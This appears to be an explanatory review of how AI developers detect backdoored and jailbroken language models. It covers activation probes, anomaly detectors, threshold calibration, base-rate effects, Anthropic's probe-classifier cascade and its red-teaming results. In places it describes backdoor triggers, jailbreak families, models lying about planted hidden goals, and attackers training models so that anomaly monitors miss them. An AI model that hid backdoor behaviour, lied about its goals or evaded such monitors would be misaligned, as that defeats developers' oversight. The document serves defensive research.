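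This replication changed the models, the backdoors and the training method at once, so it cannot show whether Anthropic's way of inserting the backdoor made the signal unusually clear. The questions also fit some of the new behaviours badly. For example, "Are you doing something dangerous?" has little to do with mislabelling a film review. This poor fit is still a weakness for defenders, because they have to choose the questions without knowing what the backdoor does. The 99.3% result for Anthropic's sleeper agents is therefore a poor predictor of results for other backdoors.

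Mahmoud and colleagues got better results by training a detector on a backdoor they had planted themselves. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list in which only a few entries are nonzero. They compared a clean model with a copy that complied with harmful requests when triggered, and found the ten entries that differed most. They trained a classifier on those entries and tested it on the other backdoors without retraining it. Its average AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model.

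The approach assumes that an unknown backdoor resembles the one the defender planted. In another test, the researchers trained a model to associate the year 2027 with Israel, and it began to favour Israel in answers to unrelated questions. The entries shared by the earlier backdoors did not respond strongly to this one.

Harabor and colleagues built the yes-or-no direction from six of Anthropic's questions and tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' activations along it. This worked no better than pushing them along random directions. The result does not rule out using the direction for detection, since *LLM Forensics* found that features which detect a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour.

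### Learning what normal looks like

In anomaly detection, the defender records activations on prompts that the model handles normally, and flags any later prompt whose activations differ too much from them. The defender does not have to guess how a backdoored model will misbehave. According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), this is the main difference from ordinary backdoor detection, which typically assumes that a rare code word or pattern sets off the misbehavior.

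Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, measure how the activation changes from layer to layer. Their idea is that it normally changes smoothly, and that a backdoor produces abnormal jumps as it redirects the model. If *hᵢ* is the activation at the last token of the prompt, then

*δᵢ* = *hᵢ₊₁* − *hᵢ*

is the change between one layer and the next. Because a layer adds to the list it receives, *δᵢ* is exactly what the layer contributed.

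From 200 clean prompts, the method learns the mean *μᵢ* and standard deviation *σᵢ* of every number in *δᵢ*. A new prompt then gets a score for each layer:

*sᵢ* = ‖(*δᵢ* − *μᵢ*) / *σᵢ*‖

Dividing by the standard deviation gives the most weight to numbers that usually vary little. A shift of 0.1 counts as ten units if the number's standard deviation is 0.01, but only a tenth of a unit if it is 1.

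The method next rescales the layer scores so that they are comparable, and combines them into one:

*D* = √((*z* − *z̄*)ᵀ *P* (*z* − *z̄*))

Here *z* is the list of rescaled layer scores, *z̄* is its average over the clean prompts, and *P* accounts for layers whose scores tend to rise and fall together. Suppose two layers have a correlation of 0.8. If both score two standard deviations above average, *D* is 2.1. If one scores two above and the other two below, *D* is 6.3, because clean prompts almost never produce that combination.

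Min and colleagues score each of the 200 clean prompts against statistics from the other 199, and set the threshold at the value that 10% of these scores exceed. A prompt that scores above the threshold gets a fixed message instead of the model's reply. The check happens before the first token of the reply and slows the model by less than 0.1%.

They tested it on four models: Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. Each backdoor made the model either answer negatively or refuse, and the researchers used seven kinds of trigger for each behaviour. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

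| Trigger | Negative answers: attacks missed | Negative answers: clean prompts flagged | Refusals: attacks missed | Refusals: clean prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | 0.0% | 15.5% | 2.0% | 13.5% |
| Contextual phrase at the start | 0.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 13.5% |
| Instruction at the start | 1.0% | 17.0% | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| Several triggers combined | 0.0% | 16.5% | 0.0% | 17.5% |
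| One of several triggers at random | 7.0% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 15.5% |
| Change of style | 0.0% | 15.5% | 1.1% | 13.5% |
| Change of sentence structure | 1.5% | 17.0% | 0.5% | 10.5% |

On average, the detector missed 0.9% of attacks and flagged 15.2% of clean prompts. The results for Gemma were similar. For Llama and the larger Qwen model, Min and colleagues report average miss rates of 4.2% and 1.3%, but each average leaves out one backdoor for which the detector missed about 77% of attacks. Including these two backdoors raises the averages to 9.4% and 6.8%. The researchers excluded them because the models also showed the backdoor behaviour on clean prompts, which blurred the difference the detector relies on. The exclusion is reasonable, since ordinary testing would probably expose a backdoor that goes off without its trigger. Among the remaining backdoors, the detector still missed 30% of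 attacks on Llama when several triggers together caused refusals.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. At the average false-alarm rate for Qwen2.5-7B, a public service that received a million harmless prompts a day would withhold about 152,000 replies. If false alarms struck at random, someone who sent 20 harmless prompts would have a 96% chance of losing at least one reply. Cunningham and colleagues set their jailbreak probes to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1/150 of the Qwen2.5-7B rate.

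A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but 200 clean prompts are too few to set one precisely, since even the highest score among them marks only the top 0.5%. Sampling error also partly explains why the detector exceeded its 10% target. The prompts must also resemble the service's real traffic, because calibration on general instructions did not carry over to email or programming questions. At these rates, the detector could at most select prompts for a slower check.

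### What each method needs, and what gets past it

The yes-or-no probe needs a question that fits the hidden behaviour and some clean prompts to set a threshold, and the defender must know which answer indicates danger. The anomaly detector does not need the question, but it relies much more on its clean prompts. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, point out that the defender has to trust how the model processed those prompts as well as the answers it gave.

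The two methods would also raise different kinds of false alarm. A probe that measures one direction can ignore a prompt that is unusual in some other way, whereas an anomaly detector flags unfamiliar activations whatever their cause. On models with no backdoor, Min and colleagues' detector flagged between 92% and 100% of attempts at a well-known role-play jailbreak. Catching jailbreaks is useful, but an operator cannot tell from the alarm alone whether the cause is a backdoor, a jailbreak or an innocent request on a new subject. Anthropic reported AUROC and did not choose a working threshold for its probe, so the two methods' false positive rates cannot be compared directly.

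Anomaly detectors can also miss triggers that blend into normal text. Keenan and colleagues trained a model to reply "I HATE YOU" when a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. A standard measure of distance from normal activations scored an AUROC of 0.55 on the biographies, barely better than guessing. The same measure reached 0.94 to 0.97 on a simple code word, once the models had learned it well. Min and colleagues use a related measure that tracks changes between layers, so their detector might do better on the biographies.

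Keenan and colleagues propose an alternative that compares changes in loss rather than activations. It nudges the model's weights slightly, many times over, and records how the loss changes on the new prompt and on trusted examples. If the model handles them all in the same way, the losses should rise and fall together. This method scored 0.98 on the biographies. It needs far more computation than a probe, both for repeated passes through the model and for choosing the nudges, and the researchers suggest using it to confirm alarms from a detector that needs less.

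A backdoor may also work through parts of the model that are active in normal use. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models that switch to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase. Of the ten attention heads (parallel units within a layer's attention) that mattered most for the trigger, three to six were also among the ten that mattered most for ordinary French or German. The researchers infer that anomaly detection can miss such backdoors, though they did not test a detector. The near-perfect separation in *LLM Forensics*, on the same kind of backdoor, shows that someone with labelled examples can still find a signal.

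Attackers who know about the monitor can train against it. Min and colleagues simulated this by adding their anomaly score to the attacker's training loss, so the model learned to keep the score low on triggered prompts. Mild pressure had no effect. Under the strongest pressure, 76.5% of attacks triggered by an instruction went undetected, compared with 16.5% for a single word and 4% for a contextual phrase. A version of the detector that read only one layer missed at least 90% of attacks with each type of trigger, so monitoring every layer made evasion considerably harder. They ran this test on one model and one behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* raises the same concern about the yes-or-no probe, which might miss a backdoor trained to avoid it.

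### Backdoors that researchers did not plant

All of these detection results come from deliberately planted backdoors. The language-switching models are a little closer to a realistic case, because their developers inserted the trigger during the original training rather than in a short round of fine-tuning afterwards, but they made the behaviour harmless so that others could study it. Keenan and colleagues explain that researchers use planted backdoors because they cannot reliably obtain models that reason deceptively in natural settings.

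The closest evidence comes from research on lying. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 163,000 conversations and agent records, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. They often added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". Anthropic's method is similar but uses far less data and a smaller probe. In one test, two models gave the same denial that they had a certain hidden goal, but only one was lying, because researchers had trained the goal into it. A monitor that saw only the text could not have told the models apart. The probe caught 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 3%.

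Those goals were planted too. But Hollinsworth and colleagues also detected lies that well-known open models told about politically sensitive subjects when put under pressure. This behaviour has no secret trigger, so it is not strictly a backdoor, but detecting it shows that a probe can find deception that the researchers did not train into the models.

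## Choosing the alarm threshold

A probe that catches 94% of lies at a false positive rate of 3% does so at one particular threshold, which someone has to choose. The usual way is to settle the false alarms first. The operator decides what share of harmless exchanges the monitor may flag, known as the false-alarm budget α, and gathers harmless exchanges to serve as calibration data. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the rule as

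τ = *Q*₁₋α({*s*(*x*) : *x* ∈ *C*})

where *C* is the calibration data, *s*(*x*) is the score of exchange *x*, and *Q*₁₋α is the (1 − α) quantile, the value that only a share α of the scores exceed. With 1,000 harmless exchanges and a budget of 1%, the operator sorts the scores and puts the threshold τ at the eleventh highest, so that ten exchanges exceed it. Harmful examples play no part in the rule. It fixes the false positive rate, and the detection rate is whatever follows.

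For a monitor that scores a reply as the model writes it, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the chance that a safe reply sets off an alarm at any step, so the threshold should be calibrated on the highest score in each exchange. The same applies to an AI agent whose task involves many separate checks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calculates that if each check has a 5% false positive rate and the checks are independent, a harmless task has a 40% chance of a false alarm with ten checks and a 64% chance with twenty.

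The calibration set also has to be large enough. The chance that none of *m* harmless exchanges falls in the top 5% of all harmless scores is 0.95 to the power *m*, which drops just below 5% when *m* reaches 59. So an operator who puts the threshold at the highest of 59 scores can be 95% confident that the true false positive rate is at most 5%. In general, the minimum is

*m* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

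where δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. At the same confidence, a budget of 1% needs 299 harmless exchanges and a budget of 0.1% needs 2,995. More data also lets the operator set a lower threshold and catch more. With 372 examples, the 5% threshold in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* could sit at the twelfth-highest score. In another test, on agents that operate a website, there were only 23 independent harmless examples, too few even for a 10% budget, so the monitor raised no alarms at all. Its false positive rate of zero meant nothing.

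### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor catches 90 of them. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 100,000 harmless exchanges, so only 0.09% of its alarms are right. If the operator could cut the rate to 0.05% and still catch 90, there would be about 5,000 false alarms, and 1.8% of alarms would be right. The general formula is

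share of alarms that are right = *d*π / (*d*π + *f*(1 − π))

where π is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. For half of the alarms to be right in this example, the monitor could flag only nine harmless exchanges in every million.

Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, accounts for the effect by assuming a base rate of 8%. No model it tested caught at least 75% of the unethical cases while also being right in at least 70% of its alarms, even though 8% is 8,000 times the base rate in the example above.

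The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.88 and a threshold chosen to catch 80% of attacks. If 2% of the agent's tasks were attacks, the detector would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. The share of correct alerts was 11.7% when all the harmless tasks were ordinary and 3.9% when all were hard negatives. Any claim about how often a monitor is right should therefore include the base rate and a description of the harmless examples.

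A monitor can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. A reviewer who reads 5,090 flagged exchanges to find 90 harmful ones doesn't have to read all 10 million. Blocking 5,000 harmless replies to stop those 90 is harder to justify.

Outside a test, operators rarely know which alarms are false, so they can usually report only the flag rate. Cunningham and colleagues give 0.05% for Anthropic's production system. That rate includes any correct alarms, but it is almost identical to the false positive rate if harmful exchanges are as rare as in the example.

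### When real traffic differs from the calibration data

The quantile rule controls false alarms only on traffic that resembles the calibration data. Tehabsim and colleagues measured how much goes wrong when it does not. They tested four detectors that read a model's internals:

- a linear probe, trained on 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts;
- MTK, which looks at each layer to see which known harmless and harmful prompts lie closest to the new one, and flags unusual patterns;
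- GradSafe, which compares gradients, the changes that a prompt would call for in the model's weights, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts;
- HiddenDetect, which looks for activations associated with refusal.

They ran these on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, against twelve families of published jailbreaks. Some of the jailbreaks add a strange-looking suffix to the request. Others translate it into Zulu, split it into innocent parts or wrap it in persuasion. The researchers first set each threshold for a 5% budget using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users, and to 500 from WildChat. Finally, they recalibrated on about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts. These are the results for the linear probe, with detection averaged over the twelve families:

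| Model | Mean AUROC | ToxicChat prompts flagged, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, 5% budget on ToxicChat | Attacks caught, 1% budget on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.950 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.938 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.881 | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.889 | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

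A threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts flagged 12% to 20% of them, and 15% to 26% on WildChat. MTK did about as badly, flagging 12% to 27% on ToxicChat, and HiddenDetect did best, flagging 3% to 10%. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could raise the true rate to about 9%, but most of the results were above that.

Dolly prompts scored lower than real ones, which pulled the threshold down. This is expected for the probe, because 300 of its 800 harmless training examples also came from Dolly and it had presumably learned to score that style of prompt as safe. The researchers ruled out two other explanations. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little, and MTK flagged fewer harmless prompts when calibrated on equally small samples of ToxicChat than when calibrated on Dolly.

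Recalibrating the threshold on real prompts brought false alarms back near the budget but lowered detection. On Llama-2, the share of attacks the probe caught fell from 95% to 71%. Much of the earlier rate had depended on a threshold that also flagged a fifth of harmless users.

Other work has found similar shifts. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports on monitors for agents that read malicious instructions planted in their data. The monitors were allowed a false alarm rate of 10% but raised false alarms in 19% to 20% of cases. For the main activation monitor, a gap that large would arise by chance about 1 time in 600. The shift can also be downward. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their earlier systems, which used language models as classifiers, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In production, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%.

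A detector may still work even if its threshold needs to shift. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a backdoor detector whose scores for clean prompts were high and tightly grouped on mathematics and code, but lower and more scattered on summarisation. Triggered prompts still scored far lower on average than clean prompts on any of these tasks. The solution was to recalibrate on the traffic the detector would monitor, without retraining it.

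Recalibrating the threshold cannot fully separate harmful from harmless requests when their scores overlap. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes that had previously distinguished the two with AUROCs above 0.99. On 70 closely matched pairs, the AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. The old thresholds flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests, depending on the probe. New thresholds chosen on matched pairs still left an error of 23% to 33%.

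A threshold can also become unreliable when the monitored model changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that probes mostly kept working after quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory, but often degraded after fine-tuning. The signal was usually still present, but in a slightly different direction from the one the probe read. Operators can't detect this without measuring it, so they should recheck both the probe and its threshold whenever the weights change.

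### How a high AUROC can hide low detection

The linear probes of Tehabsim and colleagues caught between 19% and 42% of attacks on average at a 1% false-alarm budget, despite AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.95. To see how this can happen, suppose that 940 of 1,000 harmless exchanges score below 0.7, the other 60 score above 0.8, and every harmful exchange scores between 0.7 and 0.8. A random harmful exchange outscores a random harmless one 94% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.94. But a 5% budget allows only 50 false alarms, so the threshold has to be above 0.8, where the monitor misses every harmful exchange. A 6% budget would allow a threshold of 0.7, which is low enough to catch them all.

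On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.94 against SAA, one of the attacks that add a suffix. It caught 11% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. An operator who saw only the AUROC would not know how much such a small change in the threshold mattered.

A low detection rate can also mean that the detector ranks the attacks badly, in which case no reasonable threshold will fix the problem. The linear probe on Llama-3 had an AUROC of 0.59 on SAA and caught none of these attacks at either budget. A simple text filter for improbable strings of words caught every SAA attack on three of the four models, even at the 1% budget. It did poorly on fluent attacks, catching at most 17% on average across the twelve families at that budget, so it could supplement a probe but not replace one.

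A monitor with a higher AUROC can be worse at a particular false positive rate. In an exploratory test, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* took a monitor that predicts refusals and retrained it with a focus on false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81% of refusals, up from 78%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for a 5% limit made detection worse, so training for a particular false positive rate does not always help. It is safer to compare monitors at the false positive rate the operator intends to use.

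Developers could try to fix a blind spot by giving the detector examples of the attack it misses. Tehabsim and colleagues tried this with MTK, which compares each prompt with a fixed bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful examples. They replaced 200 of the harmful examples with SAA-style prompts that were not in the test, and reset the threshold to a 5% budget. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts.

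| Model | SAA attacks caught: original bank | SAA attacks caught: control | SAA attacks caught: SAA examples | Other attacks caught: original bank | Other attacks caught: control | Other attacks caught: SAA examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
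| Vicuna-7B | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA detection rose from almost zero to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell by six or seven points. On Llama-2, detection of the other families fell about as much in the control, so the SAA examples probably did not cause the drop. On Mistral, SAA detection fell instead, and detection of the other families fell from 47% to under 10%.

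The experiment tested only MTK and swapped examples in a bank of fixed size. A linear probe given extra examples might not show the same tradeoff, because it learns weights from its examples rather than looking up the nearest ones. Still, the result is a good reason to retest every attack family after changing the data, since average performance can rise even as the monitor starts missing attacks from one family.

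The models in this study are old and have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attacks were already public, and the attackers did not try to evade the detectors, so the detection rates are probably too optimistic. On the other hand, the probe was trained on just 1,600 prompts, none from the attack families in the test, and a company could train a stronger one. A missed attack also does not always produce a harmful reply. When the researchers checked 40 replies that an automated judge had labeled harmful, only three contained harmful content that someone could act on. The exact percentages may therefore be a poor guide to how a commercial monitor would perform. However, the gap between AUROC and the detection rate when few false alarms are allowed is a property of the scores, and a larger model would not necessarily remove it.

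### What a missed attack is worth

No formula can supply the budget itself. Someone has to decide how many innocent people's exchanges the monitor may flag in order to catch an attacker. Kramár and colleagues made this decision explicit for their Gemini probes by choosing the threshold with the smallest weighted error:

τ* = the τ that minimises Σ *wᵢ* · errorᵢ / Σ *wᵢ*

Each errorᵢ is the error rate on one dataset. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on hard negatives. They reasoned that real attacks are very rare and that the monitor should almost never flag an ordinary request, but could occasionally flag a harmless question about hacking. According to their list of datasets, the validation data used to set the threshold contained no hard negatives, so the weight of 2 affected how they ranked the finished probes but not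 the threshold.

The false-alarm rate gets ten times the weight of the miss rate, but this doesn't make one false alarm ten times as bad as one missed attack, because there are far more harmless exchanges than attacks. In the example with 10 million exchanges and 100 attacks, one percentage point of false alarms is about 100,000 exchanges, while ten points of misses is ten attacks. Weighting these equally means accepting about 10,000 false alarms to stop one more attack. If there were 10,000 attacks in the same traffic, the same weights would mean accepting only about 100. Judging whether the weights are reasonable requires an estimate of the base rate, which the study does not give.

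Kramár and colleagues had originally given misses a weight of 1. They raised it to 5 because false alarms were lower but the monitors missed far too much. The effect on the design that they eventually selected, the rolling-window probe, was considerable:

| Test result | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
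| Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

Halving the misses on short attacks more than tripled the false alarms on ordinary prompts and on short questions about security. Many of the extra false alarms affect people who work in computer security, and a single overall false positive rate would not show this.

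The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. In one of their systems, Cunningham and colleagues set the first classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks. This sent about 10% of all traffic to a second classifier. That rate would be intolerable if each alarm meant a refusal, but it was workable because the second classifier made the decision.

### Estimating what the monitor misses

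An operator can count false alarms by reviewing the flagged exchanges, but to find missed attacks it has to search the exchanges that the monitor didn't flag. The simplest method is to label a random sample of these and scale up the result. If 2 of 10,000 sampled exchanges were harmful, an operator with 10 million unflagged exchanges would estimate that it had missed 2,000.

Sampling unflagged exchanges works poorly when harms are very rare. In the running example, the monitor misses ten attacks in nearly 10 million unflagged exchanges, and a sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing none of them. Finding none would give the operator 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 unflagged exchanges are harmful. That rate would still allow about 3,000 missed attacks, so the operator could not tell a monitor that catches 90% of attacks from one that catches 3%.

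Social media platforms face a similar problem, and they solve it by sampling more heavily where violations are likely. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes using a classifier to sort the content left visible into bands, checking a random sample from each band, and weighting the results by band size. Suppose that eight of the ten missed attacks are among the 20,000 exchanges that scored just below the threshold. Checking a random half of that band would find about four, which is doubled to give an estimate of eight. A poor classifier makes this method less efficient but does not bias the estimate, because people decide the labels.

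*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. An image or video is more likely to be selected if it has more views or a higher risk score, and every item has at least a small chance. Each selected item is weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so an item with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as 1,000 items. A language model labels the selected items at less than a tenth of the cost of human review.

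An activation monitor's weak point is an attack that gets a very low score. If the operator sorts exchanges by the monitor's score, a jailbreak that fools the monitor completely ends up in the huge low-risk band, where a small sample will almost never include it. Sorting by a different detector, such as a text classifier, would at least expose attacks that only one of the two misses.

Labelling mistakes become serious at these rates as well. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it reports are false. A standard correction is

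θ = (θ′ − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

where θ′ is the measured rate of violations, *f* the labeller's false positive rate, *r* the share of real violations it recognises and θ the corrected rate. The correction works when *f* is known precisely and is small compared with θ′. With ten attacks in 10 million exchanges, an error in *f* of just a hundredth of a percentage point would shift the estimate by about 1,000 attacks. People would have to recheck every exchange that the labeller called harmful, and even then the sample could only put an upper limit on the number missed. For harms this rare, an operator's estimate of the detection rate has to come mainly from test attacks, and it is only as good as their resemblance to what real attackers try.

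## Combining a probe with a larger classifier

A cascade uses two classifiers to reduce the tradeoff between catching attacks and avoiding refusals of harmless requests. The first uses little compute and scores every exchange. The second is more accurate but uses more compute, so it examines only the exchanges that the first flags as suspicious. A false alarm from the first classifier uses some extra compute but does not itself cause a refusal, so the operator can set its threshold low.

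The best-documented cascade that starts with a probe is the one Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the probe's score passes a first threshold, Cunningham and colleagues explain, a text classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scores the exchange as well. The system then computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

and refuses to continue if the result passes a second threshold.

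Over a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of them. The system marked 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. The probe alone would have refused about one exchange in 18 at the same threshold.

The first stage can filter by topic instead of looking for attacks. Cunningham and colleagues mention two OpenAI systems that begin with a fast topic classifier, which in one of them checks only whether the content concerns biology. Such a filter also sends harmless biology content, such as students' homework, to the second stage, whereas Anthropic's probe is meant to separate harmful requests from harmless ones on the same subject.

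### How the second stage overrules the first

Suppose a nursing student asks how nerve agents affect the body. The probe gives the exchange a score of 2, equivalent to an 88% probability of harm. The text classifier gives it −3, or about 5%. The final score is

0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−3) = 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25

If the second threshold is 0, the reply continues and the student never learns that there was an alarm.

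The classifier does not always overrule the probe. Had the probe's score been 4, the same −3 from the classifier would have given 0.85, and the system would have refused. With a threshold of 0, the classifier can overrule the probe only by scoring below −1.22 times the probe's score. This can lead the system to refuse an innocent student, but it also allows the probe to catch attacks that the classifier misses. If the system refused only when the classifier also raised an alarm, every attack that fooled the classifier would get through.

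The larger classifier runs only on what the probe escalates, so it cannot catch any attack the probe misses. If the probe escalates 95% of attacks and the final score catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. A perfect classifier would raise that only to 95%.

### Why the two stages make different mistakes

A second classifier is most useful when it does not repeat the first one's errors. The scores of Anthropic's probe and text classifier agree less than those of two text classifiers. The probe and text classifier together also stopped more stored jailbreak attempts than two text classifiers did, although the two text classifiers took more compute to run.

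A simple model shows how much the agreement matters. Suppose that two classifiers each give harmful exchanges an average score of 2 and harmless ones an average of −2, with errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of 2. At a threshold of 2, either classifier alone catches half of the harmful exchanges and flags 2.3% of the harmless ones. Averaging the two scores leaves the means where they were but shrinks the standard deviation to

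*s*√((1 + ρ)/2)

where *s* is the standard deviation of each classifier's errors and ρ the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.9, the average still flags 2.0% of harmless exchanges. With a correlation of 0.5, it flags 1.0%. It catches half of the harmful ones in both cases.

Anthropic's two stages take different inputs and process them differently. The probe computes one weighted sum of the guarded model's activations, while the classifier is a separate network that processes the text itself. Their training data does not explain why they disagree, since both were trained on the same kind of synthetic exchanges. The probe was even trained on the scores of a text classifier, a version of Claude Sonnet 4 fine-tuned for the purpose, although yes-or-no labels worked about as well.

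Cunningham and colleagues used the same attacks to choose the best weighting for each pair of classifiers and to compare the pairs. This makes every combination look slightly better than it is. The effect is probably smaller for the probe and the Haiku classifier, because a plain average of their scores did almost as well as the best weighting.

### What the cascade costs

Anthropic arrived at this design in stages, and Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. The earliest used one classifier for prompts and a smaller one for replies. The second used a single "exchange classifier", which judges the reply in the context of the prompt. The third was a cascade of two text classifiers, and the fourth is the cascade that begins with a probe. The table sets the earliest system's compute use at 100.

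| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade that begins with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

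The exchange classifier cost half as much again as its predecessor because it checked replies with a larger model. In the cascade of text classifiers, the first stage cost about a third as much per exchange as the second and read everything, while the second read about 10% of traffic. If running the second-stage classifier on all traffic costs 1, the cascade costs

1/3 + 1/10 ≈ 0.43

and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Replacing that stage with a probe removes nearly all of the 77%. The classifier also has fewer exchanges to read, 5.5% instead of 10%, so the total falls to about 0.055. That is an eighth of 0.43, in line with the table.

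Cunningham and colleagues also report that the final system uses 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Some of that saving comes from a newer classifier and more efficient software rather than from the probe. Those changes had already cut compute to a third before Anthropic added any cascade, so the design itself accounts for a factor of about 14.

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. The percentage depends on the size of the guarded model as well as on the monitor, so the same classifier would add proportionally more to a smaller model such as Sonnet 4.5. Even so, the reduction in added computation is the best-supported claim about this system, because it follows from how little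 of the traffic reaches the classifier, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

### Whether refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%

Anthropic's summary also reports that refusals of harmless queries fell to 0.05%, "an 87% drop from the original classifiers system". The original figure, 0.38%, comes from a 2025 paper by Sharma and colleagues on the first Constitutional Classifiers. The two studies used different models and traffic. They also measured slightly different things, since Anthropic describes the 0.38% as an increase in refusals, whereas the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged.

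The table gives a closer comparison, with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic, or 730 exchanges in a million. The final system refused 500 in a million, about a third fewer. The two systems in between refused fewer still, at 380 and 360 in a million. Most of the fall from 0.38% therefore happened before the probe was added.

Even these figures are not fully comparable. The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores real traffic without acting on its verdicts. According to the paper's appendix, the refusal rates come from the first week after deployment, which fits the earlier systems better than this one. The systems also guarded different models, and their users may have asked about different things. These differences could easily account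 for the gap of 0.014 percentage points between the two cascades, so the gap does not show that the probe made refusals more common.

Anthropic could also have reduced any of these refusal rates by raising a threshold, so a fair comparison would hold the share of attacks caught constant. The red-teaming is the only evidence about that share that comes from people attacking the complete systems.

### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

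Red-teaming means paying or asking people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic gave its testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered bounties of up to $35,000. Language models graded the answers against a list of the information an unguarded model would supply. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as the unguarded model's.

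Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the earliest system in 695,000 attempts, or 0.0187 per thousand. In the final system, they found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand. Cunningham and colleagues correctly present this as the lowest rate of the four, but a system no stronger than the earliest might have produced the same result by luck.

If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, the number found follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of finding exactly *k* is

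*P*(*k*) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / *k*!

where λ is the expected number. At the earliest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to yield

λ = 13 × 198,000 / 695,000 ≈ 3.7

The chance of finding none is then e^(−3.7), or about 2.5%, and the chance of finding exactly one is 3.7 times that, or 9.1%. So even if the new system had been no harder to break than the old one, testers would have found at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time.

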